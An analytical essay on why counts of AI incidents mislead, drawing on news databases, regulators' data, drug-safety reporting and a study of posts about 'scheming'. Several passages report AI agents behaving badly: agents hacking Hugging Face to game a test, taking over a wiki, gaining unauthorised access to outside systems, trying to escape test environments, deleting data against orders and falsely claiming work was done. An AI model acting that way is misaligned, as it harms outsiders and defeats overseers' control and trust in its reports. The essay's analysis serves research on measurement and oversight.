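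Incident databases can add to a media storm. In 2026 Atherton wrote on the AIID's blog that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts, The Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study. AIM searches the news, so an article like this could become another entry. AIM's cluster of encryption entries from December 2026 looks like a small storm of this kind, set off by a warning from the US National Security Agency.

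Vasterman warns against assuming that every news wave is exaggerated. Researchers can count earthquakes independently of the news, but during a news wave about a problem such as child abuse, the definition of the problem changes and victims become more willing to come forward. It may then be impossible to compare the coverage with the "real" number of cases. The same difficulty applies to chatbot harm, because people are still deciding what the term covers.

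### Harm as a share of AI news

The OECD's trend study sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes grew, some declined and some came and went. Stories about elections spiked, while stories about chatbots rose, fell and rose again.

The election spikes are hard to interpret because elections create real opportunities for harm. Someone who wants to deceive voters with a fake video will release it before the vote, which is also when reporters are looking for fake videos. The pattern for chatbots fits an attention cycle better. Chatbot use grew throughout the period, so the drop in the middle probably doesn't reflect fewer chances for harm. Chatbots may have become safer for a while, or reporters may have lost interest as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off and returned when families began to sue. A theme's share can also fall simply because another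 theme grew.

The OECD adjusts for attention mainly by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. According to the live page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, and the trend study also shows the share falling slightly between 2022 and 2025. At a conference in January 2026, the OECD described the share as stable and called it a "relative incidence rate". The name is misleading because an incidence rate in epidemiology is the number of new cases divided by the population at risk, while the OECD divides by the number of events in the news.

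The share does remove one kind of distortion. Let H be the number of harms and p the reporting propensity. Let B be the number of all AI developments that could make the news, and q the chance that one of them does. Then:

Share = (H × p) / (B × q) = (H / B) × (p / q)

If newspapers hire more technology reporters and all AI stories become twice as likely to appear, p and q both double and the share doesn't change. But a media storm about AI harm raises p much more than q, so dividing by all AI news leaves most of its effect in place.

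The other problem is B, which includes product launches, funding rounds and company results. The OECD's methodology gives about 1,000 AI-related events a day, or 30,000 a month, so 324 incidents would be about 1.1% of them. Suppose half of those events concern products and investment, and a market slump halves their number. The total would fall to 22,500 and the share would rise to 1.4%, so harm would appear to have grown by about a third because companies had less to announce.

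Between 2022 and 2025 the distortion probably went the other way. The number of incidents grew 3.5-fold but their share of AI news fell, so AI news must have grown slightly faster. Much of that growth came from an investment boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The falling share therefore doesn't establish that AI was becoming safer, but it does suggest that much of the rise in the incident count came from the general growth of AI news.

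Abraham and colleagues tried a more elaborate correction for the AIID's deepfake incidents. They used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" to estimate how much of the count was due to public attention, and the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate use. The raw count rose sharply in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022. They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but those tools did not come out until 2023. Search volume is also a questionable measure of attention alone, since people search for deepfakes partly because deepfakes are doing harm. Removing the effect of searches may therefore remove some of the harm from the series too.

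### Self-driving cars: the share, the number and the rate

Self-driving cars are the best case for testing these trends, because companies must report crashes to regulators whether or not newspapers cover them. In the OECD's study, self-driving cars' share of AIM's incidents fell from nearly 18% in 2022 to under 8% in 2025. A reader could easily conclude that the cars were doing less harm.

The number of incidents probably rose. Eighteen per cent of 92 is about 17 a month, and 8% of 324 is about 26, so the number may have grown by as much as half while the share more than halved. If the number had stayed the same, the share would have fallen to about 5%. AIM's broader definition since November 2024 may have lowered the share further by enlarging the total.

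The crash reports rose much more steeply. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since mid-2021. Its first summary listed 130 for the ten and a half months to mid-May 2022, or about 12 a month. Mengesha and colleagues cite 1,021 reports for 2025, or about 85 a month.

| Measure | Around 2022 | 2025 | Change |
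|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AIM incidents | nearly 18% | under 8% | more than halved |
| AIM incidents a month | 16 to 17 | up to 26 | up by as much as half |
| Crash reports to NHTSA a month | about 12 | 85 | × 7 |

AIM covers the whole world and includes driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so its figures are not a subset of NHTSA's. Still, the number of AIM entries per crash report fell by about three-quarters. The most likely reason is that robotaxi crashes stopped being novel, as in the fourth stage of Downs's cycle. The typical crash may also have become less serious as robotaxi fleets grew, since NHTSA's figures include minor collisions, including some in which another driver was at fault.

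A sevenfold rise in crash reports doesn't mean the cars became more dangerous. NHTSA's order does not make companies report the miles they drive, so there is no official national mileage total for the whole period to divide the reports by. Mengesha and colleagues' figures imply that reports per mile fell by about 42% between 2024 and 2025, because mileage grew faster than reports.

Even this figure needs a correction, because NHTSA relaxed its rules in June 2025. Companies no longer had to report an automated vehicle's crash if it caused less than $1,000 of property damage and met none of the other criteria, such as an injury. If the new rule removed 200 minor crashes from the 2025 total, the true fall in crashes per mile would be about 31%. The share of crashes that get reported can therefore change in an official register as well as in the news. Newspapers don't announce when they lose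 interest in robotaxis, but the regulator publishes its rule changes with their dates, so analysts can allow for them.

Abraham and colleagues made a more formal comparison, using the AIID instead of AIM and California's collision records. State law requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage once a year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID gained between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

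They also used rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once from the AIID's data and once from the state's. The two classifications agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. They found five abrupt shifts in the state's series and three in the AIID's, and only two of them coincided. The paper describes the period as 85 months, but its start and end dates are 74 months apart.

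This is a somewhat unfair test of the AIID, because with so few incidents a month, the correlation would be low even if reporters picked collisions at random. The test still shows that the monthly count is little use for tracking collisions, whether because of biased selection or small numbers.

The AIID's self-driving series jumped after the fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018, then returned to its usual level within 6 to 12 months. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as crisis and recovery, in which regulators and companies reacted and the danger fell. Uber did suspend its tests, so this is probably partly right. But a media storm would produce the same pattern even if the danger had not changed. Abraham and colleagues did not adjust for media attention in this case because they judged its effects to be brief.

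Their mileage data cover December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the raw number of AIID incidents was flat and incidents per mile declined, which they take as a sign that growing use accounts for the incidents. But the decline was not statistically significant. If the rate were constant, random variation would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time, so the data are consistent with either a falling rate or a constant one.

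### Google Flu Trends and outbreak alerts

A measure of attention can follow a harm closely for years and then stop. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Its developers had compared 50 million common searches with past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures held back for testing, and they came out a week or two before the CDC's own.

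*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. The system missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google revised it. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure. A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate.

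Alarming news about flu may have made healthy people search for symptoms, but Lazer and colleagues pointed out that this couldn't explain errors lasting more than two years. They put more weight on two other causes. The developers had picked search terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some of the matches were bound to be coincidences, such as searches that merely peaked in winter. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting further searches, which altered what people typed.

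Incident counts depend on a similar link between the number of harms and the number of news stories, but journalism and AIM's software keep changing. The failure of Google Flu Trends was easy to detect because the CDC published its own figures every week. Most AI harms have no such benchmark, so a count could drift just as far without anyone noticing.

News monitoring has been much more successful at detecting new outbreaks. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) searches the world's news for signs of disease, and its analysts pass on what looks important. *The Global Public Health Intelligence Network and Early Warning Outbreak Detection* (Mykhalovskiy and Weir, 2006) reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) verified 578 outbreaks between July 1998 and August 2001, and that GPHIN was the first to detect 56% of them. In November 2002, GPHIN found Chinese news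 of a respiratory outbreak in Guangdong, more than two months before China notified the WHO of the disease later named SARS.

GPHIN succeeded because it needed only one report of an outbreak to be true, whereas Google Flu Trends had to estimate how much illness there was each week, which required a stable relationship between searches and sickness. The WHO then checked GPHIN's reports with local doctors and officials. A media storm that doubled the number of articles would have made more work for the analysts, but it would not have doubled the number of verified outbreaks.

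AIM and the AIID could serve as alarms in the same way if somebody investigates the entries. Abraham and colleagues propose something close to this, in which panels of experts read the incidents and judge what stage a harm has reached. As a demonstration, they used AIID entries to identify three turning points for self-driving cars in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in 2023. But they already knew the outcome and had seen the state's collision data. A fairer test would ask a panel to judge before the official figures came out.

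## Reports that people and companies file

A news story about AI harm enters the AIID only if somebody submits it, and few people do. Of 5,866 submissions to the archive, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the archive as it stood in March 2025 and found that most submitters had filed one report, while a handful had filed hundreds. The most prolific were current or former AIID editors. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that most of the top contributors come from civil society, and describes the lack of support from industry and government as a weakness of such archives.

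The yearly total therefore depends on how much time a small group of people can spare. If one of the most active of them took three months off, the count would probably fall, and the chart would not show why.

The number of reports attached to each incident has the same problem. The archive held 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, about five each, but the number for a single incident ranged from 1 to 58. An incident with 58 reports may simply have had a more diligent submitter than one with two, rather than having caused more public concern, since somebody who cares about a case can add every article on it in an afternoon.

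### How the AIID turns submissions into a count

Under the AI Incident Database's editorial guide, updated in October 2026, an editor first files a submitted article as a report, then decides whether it belongs to an existing incident or describes a new one. A new incident needs a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. If a second newspaper covers the event, or the victim sues a year later, the editor adds another report to the same incident. This protects against duplicates much better than AIM's four-day window does.

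The rules still leave room for judgement. The guide now allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for separate events within it, so a deepfake scam campaign with five well-documented episodes could produce one entry or six.

Editors add incidents to past years. They also merge and relabel old records, which can change the number of incidents listed under a company or product. Anyone who cites a figure from the archive should therefore give the download date.

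The most visible irregularity in the series comes from data collection. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a post on the AIID's own blog, three business students noted that the archive took in fewer reports in 2022. They attributed this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Reports then jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. An artificially low starting year exaggerates later growth. For example, if normal collection would have produced 100 entries in one year and 160 in the next, but limited collection cut the first figure to 80, the count would double even though the real increase was 60%.

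### Under-reporting and publicity in drug safety

Researchers know far more about voluntary reporting of drug side effects than of AI harms. In many countries, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report suspected side effects to a regulator, and researchers have compared these reports with more thorough searches of medical records. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

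In the middle half of the studies, between 82% and 98% of reactions went unreported, so 2% to 18% were reported. At those rates, 100 reports could represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions. In some studies of general practice, the median share that went unreported fell from 95% for all reactions to 80% for serious ones, but in several hospital studies it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions.

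Publicity can greatly change how likely people are to file a report. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet that tens of thousands of New Zealanders took, moved production to another country. The new tablets looked and tasted different but had the same active ingredient. New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in 30 years. After the change, and heavy press and television coverage of patients' complaints, it received more than 1,400 in 18 months, roughly a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009, *Thyroxine: Anatomy of a Health Scare*). Some patients may really have reacted to the new tablets, but nobody has found a change in the drug that could explain an increase of that size.

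Familiarity may reduce reporting. In 1984 the British researcher J. C. P. Weber noticed that reports about new anti-inflammatory drugs rose until about the end of their second year on the market and then fell, although doctors were still prescribing them. A plausible explanation is that doctors stop reporting side effects they have come to expect. This "Weber effect" makes a drug look as if it is getting safer as it ages.

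More recent American data fit neither pattern well. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) looked for the Weber effect in 62 drugs approved in the US between 2006 and 2010, and most didn't show it. In *Stimulated Reporting* (2014), Hoffman and colleagues also found little sign of surges after the regulator's safety alerts. One reason may be that American drug companies must pass on the reports they receive, and supply most of the total, so the count depends less on how keen individual doctors are to report. A regulator's alert is also much less likely to reach patients than alarming television coverage.

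Some voluntary systems receive reports of nearly all the incidents they cover. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator. A collision with a goose usually leaves a dent or a carcass, and pilots, mechanics and airport staff all know where to report it. At least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. Air traffic service staff contribute 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%.

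Few of these advantages apply to AI harms. A user who becomes more isolated after months of talking to a chatbot has no visible damage to point to, and may not connect the two until they read a news story about such a link. No profession is responsible for noticing these cases, as doctors are for harm from drugs. The share of AI harms that get reported could easily be below 6%, though the drug figures can't establish that.

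The Eltroxin surge is probably the best guide from drug safety to how the number of reports from AI users will change. A widely watched documentary about a chatbot could multiply the reports even if the chatbot hadn't changed, and some would come from people whose troubles had other causes. Reports of each particular harm should then fade as it becomes familiar. But a drug stays the same for decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. Each release can start the cycle again, so reports should rise in a series of spikes rather than rise once and decline slowly.

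### A million reports, mostly from one company

Companies can search their own records for problems instead of waiting for complaints, so the number they report depends on how thoroughly they search.

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of online child sexual abuse, received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024, and more than a million in 2025. If these counts measured harm, AI-related child abuse would have grown about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025.

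Amazon filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Found 'High Volume' of Child Sex Abuse Material in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon had scanned data it collected from outside sources to train its AI models, looking for known abuse images. The abuse in a known image took place before the scan and usually had nothing to do with AI. Amazon said it had deliberately set a low threshold for a match, which produces many false positives. NCMEC said it could not act on the reports because Amazon had not supplied details of where the material came from.

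"The vast majority" is not an exact share, but if Amazon filed 90% of a million reports, for example, everyone else filed 100,000. That would be about 50% more than the 67,000 for 2024, assuming Amazon filed few reports that year.

US law requires online companies to report apparent child abuse material when they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. A company that never scans its training data can comply with the law without filing any reports about that data. Ranking AI developers by number of reports would therefore make Amazon look worst because it searched its training data.

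AI-generated abuse material may still be a serious problem. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Their count also depends on how much effort they make, but extra effort is unlikely to explain such a large rise, especially since video generators improved so much over the same period. This count is more informative than a total of a million reports labelled as AI, but it is much smaller and easy to overlook beside that total.

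### From dozens of agent incidents to tens of thousands

In September 2026, the reported number of security incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rose from dozens to tens of thousands within two days. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. After the hack, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic began searching their records for other cases.

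The first counts were small. On September 17, OpenAI published six incidents under a new disclosure framework, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). On September 25, it disclosed dozens of incidents involving third parties, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). The next day, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and the AI critic Gary Marcus presented this as a rising toll in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026).

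"Toll" suggests victims, and the two numbers are counts of different things. The dozens were incidents at one company that involved outside parties. The figure of tens of thousands came from unnamed sources and covered any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, at either company, in tests or in the real world. These steps included failed attempts to get around safeguards, and some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave. Marcus did quote Mills's caveat that most had caused no known real-world harm and asked about the rest, which is a fair question.

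The AIID would not count many of these cases as incidents. Its guide gives the example of a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, which is usually not even a near harm because a built-in safeguard worked. By the same reasoning, an agent that tries and fails to leave a sealed test environment has shown a worrying tendency but has not caused an incident.

The total also grows with the amount of testing. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of adversarial tests that it could not complete without escaping. At that rate, a company would record 3,000 attempts in 200,000 runs and 6,000 attempts by the same model in 400,000 runs. The rate is therefore a better measure than the total of whether models are getting safer, as long as the tests stay the same.

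Anthropic's account of its search for incidents shows that the count depended on which transcripts it checked. The company first looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and reported finding three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. A fourth incident was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

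The four incidents amount to one for every 47,000 or so transcripts in the first search, one for every 2.3 million that got the closer review, or one for every 120 million in the whole scan. None of these is a harm rate for ordinary use, because the first search concentrated on tests in which Claude was supposed to attack something, and in many of the 481 million transcripts scanned it had no opportunity to harm outsiders. The count of four also depends on how incidents are grouped. One incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so counting runs would give seven.

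This search is still more informative than the headline figure of tens of thousands, because Anthropic said how much it had searched, how it had searched and how severe a case had to be to count. A further search that found no new cases of that severity is evidence that they are rare in its records, provided the automated review didn't miss many. Less severe cases were easier to find. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further types of behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites, which had minimal impact in the cases found so far. Lowering the threshold increased the number of incidents counted without any change in the models.

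The low counts from before the searches were also misleading as evidence of safety, because some incidents had not yet been discovered or disclosed. In early September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI had not disclosed the episode until then, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI calls the episode "the wiki incident", so all of those posts count as one incident. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had rated two later cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

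By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). The number of organisations is probably the more useful of the two totals because it counts distinct outside parties and doesn't automatically rise with more internal testing. However, an alert doesn't mean that the organisation suffered harm.

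### What companies disclose by choice

Companies volunteer very little information about incidents unless there is a scandal. Since early 2023, the AIID's editors have recorded whether a system's developer or operator publicly acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found such a response for only 5.8% of new incidents. Similarly, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their study.

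General warnings about AI have become far more common. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures showing that 12% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk in their annual reports for 2023, and 72% did so for 2025. This does not mean that the danger grew sixfold. Research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings were associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include warnings regardless of their exposure to the risk. Warnings about AI may well become routine in the same way.

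### What the law requires

Mandatory reporting should produce steadier counts, since it depends less on whether people and companies are willing to report. The table summarises three laws as they stood in early December 2026. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Publication | Start |
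|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Serious incidents | No duty to publish | December 2027 or later, after a postponement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | No duty to publish | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
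| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | No duty to publish individual reports | January 2027 |

The EU's law is the broadest. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These rules have therefore probably produced few reports so far.

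The rules for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. A code of practice signed by OpenAI and other developers sets reporting deadlines from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health. In the wiki incident, agents filled somebody else's website with thousands of posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the incident didn't fit cleanly into either of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. It was unclear whether OpenAI had to report it.

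Even complete reporting under the EU's law would not give the public a count. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. They also think the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

The two American laws cover far less. California's applies only to the few developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include death or injury caused by a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or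 seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model also counts if, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, the model uses it to escape its developer's control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

OpenAI's leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users probably meets none of these tests. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot probably doesn't either, unless a court interprets losing control of a model very broadly. A voice-cloning scam that takes a pensioner's savings falls far below the threshold. California's yearly summary could therefore list no incidents in a year when AI harmed many people.

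New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to a new state office. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the law's focus on expensive models will miss a growing share of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see what people do with it, so it would have nothing to report. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend to businesses that deploy AI, and criteria based on how much autonomy a system has and which tools it can use.

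They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. A duty to report normally begins when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents closely takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. Aviation regulators deal with this by keeping voluntary schemes for learning from mistakes separate from the systems that punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that a single system rarely does both well, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information.

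The first few years of data from these laws will be especially hard to interpret, because the counts will start near zero and rise as companies learn the rules, build better monitoring and see what their competitors report. To separate this effect from a real increase in harm, a regulator would also need to collect the number of conversations or agent runs each company had that year and the share of them it checked.

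## Viral posts as evidence of AI misbehaviour

Users often post screenshots of a misbehaving AI system long before any company or newspaper reports the case. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) used such posts on X to count cases of "scheming" by AI systems. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project. They found 698 incidents between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first. They also tested whether growing attention could explain the rise, a check that people who cite incident counts seldom make.

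They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. A goal is misaligned if it differs from the intentions or interests of the system's developers or deployers. The pursuit is covert if the system hides its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight. However, the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", which requires only a misaligned goal or covert behaviour, not both. An agent that openly ignores an order not to delete files can therefore count.

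Much of the earlier evidence on scheming came from laboratory experiments, which critics found contrived. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared the field to early research on ape language, which relied too much on anecdotes and attributed too many human traits to the animals. Posts about everyday use avoid contrived settings, but they are still anecdotes.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

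The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm (such as "lie", "delete" or "wtf"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3,391,950. A cheap language model, told to keep borderline posts, removed about 95%, leaving 183,420. These are posts that might describe a relevant case, though the paper's abstract calls them "transcripts".

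A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that a transcript or screenshot seems to show misalignment or covertness and a mundane explanation is less plausible. At that score, the evidence is still partial, the behaviour is minor or there is some doubt about credibility. Of the posts about real-world use, 895 scored 5 or more. Merging posts about the same event reduced these to 698 incidents.

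Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. If the researchers had set the threshold at 6, they would have reported 182.

People checked only some of the results. The researchers read the highest-scoring incidents and those showing behaviours of particular interest. They also describe a manual review of every group of three or more posts that the software had merged, but the appendix lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for that review.

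That review made at least one mistake. It counted five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents. By the paper's own descriptions, two of the posts concern the deletion of one database, two concern the wiping of one codebase, and the fifth lists failures by several agents, like a composite entry in AIM. A few extra entries make little difference to a total of 698. However, the study dates incidents by when somebody posted about them, which may be long after they happened. The database deletion, for example, appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period.

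In typical incidents, agents deleted data, got around restrictions on what they could change, or claimed to have done work they hadn't. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse.

The best-documented cases are good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories. In the highest-scoring one, an agent published a blog post attacking a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The maintainer wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such an attack. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases of agents clearly acting against users' intentions. METR drew them from its own tests, AI companies' publications and confidential reports, so the evidence for this behaviour doesn't depend on posts on X.

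### The argument that attention can't explain the rise

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the first and last 32 days of their data and used two other series to measure attention.

| Series | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

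The share of screened posts that yielded an incident rose from 0.21% to 0.61%. If people had only started talking more about scheming, incidents should have grown about as fast as posts on the subject, and the share would have stayed about the same. The rise in the share is better evidence than a raw count because it makes it unlikely that X users simply became more hostile to AI, or more interested in scheming, and posted more of everything.

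The comparison may even be too strict, because a real increase in scheming would lead to more posts about scheming, and dividing by those posts removes part of that increase.

A constant error rate in the scoring would also make the growth look smaller than it was. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in every 1,000 screened posts, about 31 of the first month's incidents and 53 of the last month's would be false. Genuine incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, nearly eightfold.

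The researchers also fitted a regression to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47% a month. When they controlled for the daily volume of both kinds of posts, growth was slower but still statistically significant. Their adjusted coefficient works out at about 27% a month, or a rise of roughly 2.6 times between the first and last months. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 gives a similar figure, 2.9. By their own measures, the rise that attention doesn't explain is therefore closer to threefold than fivefold.

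### What else changed in those five months

The most obvious alternative explanation is that people used agents much more. An agent with access to a database can delete it, which a chatbot that only answers questions can't do. During the study period, developers released several new agentic models and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents. If people gave agents three times as many tasks, that could account for the remaining rise without agents misbehaving more often per task.

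Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider and more intensive use of agents, along with changes in reporting, may have contributed to the fivefold rise. They say that estimating a model's propensity to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which they don't have. For the same reason, they say their method can't rank models. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, likewise noted that the rise closely tracks businesses' adoption of agents.

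Much of the rise came late, which fits growing use but also fits a media storm. Incidents averaged 2.0 a day in the first month, 3.6 a day over the next 88 days, and 10.0 a day in the last month. In mid-February an OpenClaw agent wrote the blog post attacking the maintainer. Another OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, and that story accounted for 112 of the 895 high-scoring posts.

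The researchers correctly counted the 112 posts as one incident. But they couldn't remove the story's effect on other users, who may have recognised their own experience in it and posted screenshots they would otherwise have kept private. This would barely change the comparison series, because more than 99% of the screened posts did not score high enough to count. Developers could become three times as likely to post a credible failure without much change in the total volume of posts.

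Users also have an incentive to post the most striking failures, since these attract views and X shares revenue with some popular accounts. The researchers recognise that their data favour dramatic cases, but they treat reporting bias mainly as a reason to think the true number is higher. They are probably right about the number, but how to interpret the trend depends on whether the incentive to post grew, which they did not measure.

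The researchers took more care over fakes. They argue that screenshots are easier to fake than shared chat links, because users can't edit the conversation behind a link. They therefore told Claude to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, and to assume a mundane error when in doubt. These precautions should catch crude fakes, but they are much weaker against a user who secretly told an agent to misbehave and then posted only its response. The researchers accept that some false cases may remain and suggest contacting the people who posted them. The move towards agents may have made this problem worse, because chat links don't cover most agent sessions, so users have to post screenshots.

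To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.70). However, the researchers chose the posts to include both clear examples and irrelevant ones, and 52 is too few to detect an error rate of one in 1,000.

The rise could have come from a growing error rate, though not from a constant one. An agent's log contains many more actions than a chatbot's reply, so it has more that might look like deliberate disobedience. Since three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, a small shift in how convincing the posts looked could have pushed many over the threshold. It would help to know whether the 30 strongest incidents increased in number as fast as the rest, but the paper doesn't give their growth separately.

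The researchers don't examine whether X changed its ranking of posts or the data it supplied through its search interface. Their comparison would mostly cancel out a change that affected all posts about AI equally, but not a ranking change that promoted screenshots of agents' failures, because more users would learn that such posts do well and post their own.

### How the press reported the study

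When the study came out on 27 March 2026, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that chatbots were scheming against users "nearly five times as often as they did in October". TechCentral.ie's *UK research reveals how AI chatbots are increasingly ignoring human instructions* (2026) described a "fivefold increase in misconduct". Both articles reported a rise in posted cases as a rise in the behaviour itself, and "as often" suggests a rate per use, which nobody had measured. This was an easy mistake to make because the study's abstract refers to a 4.9-fold increase in "real-world incidents" and leaves out the alternative explanations.

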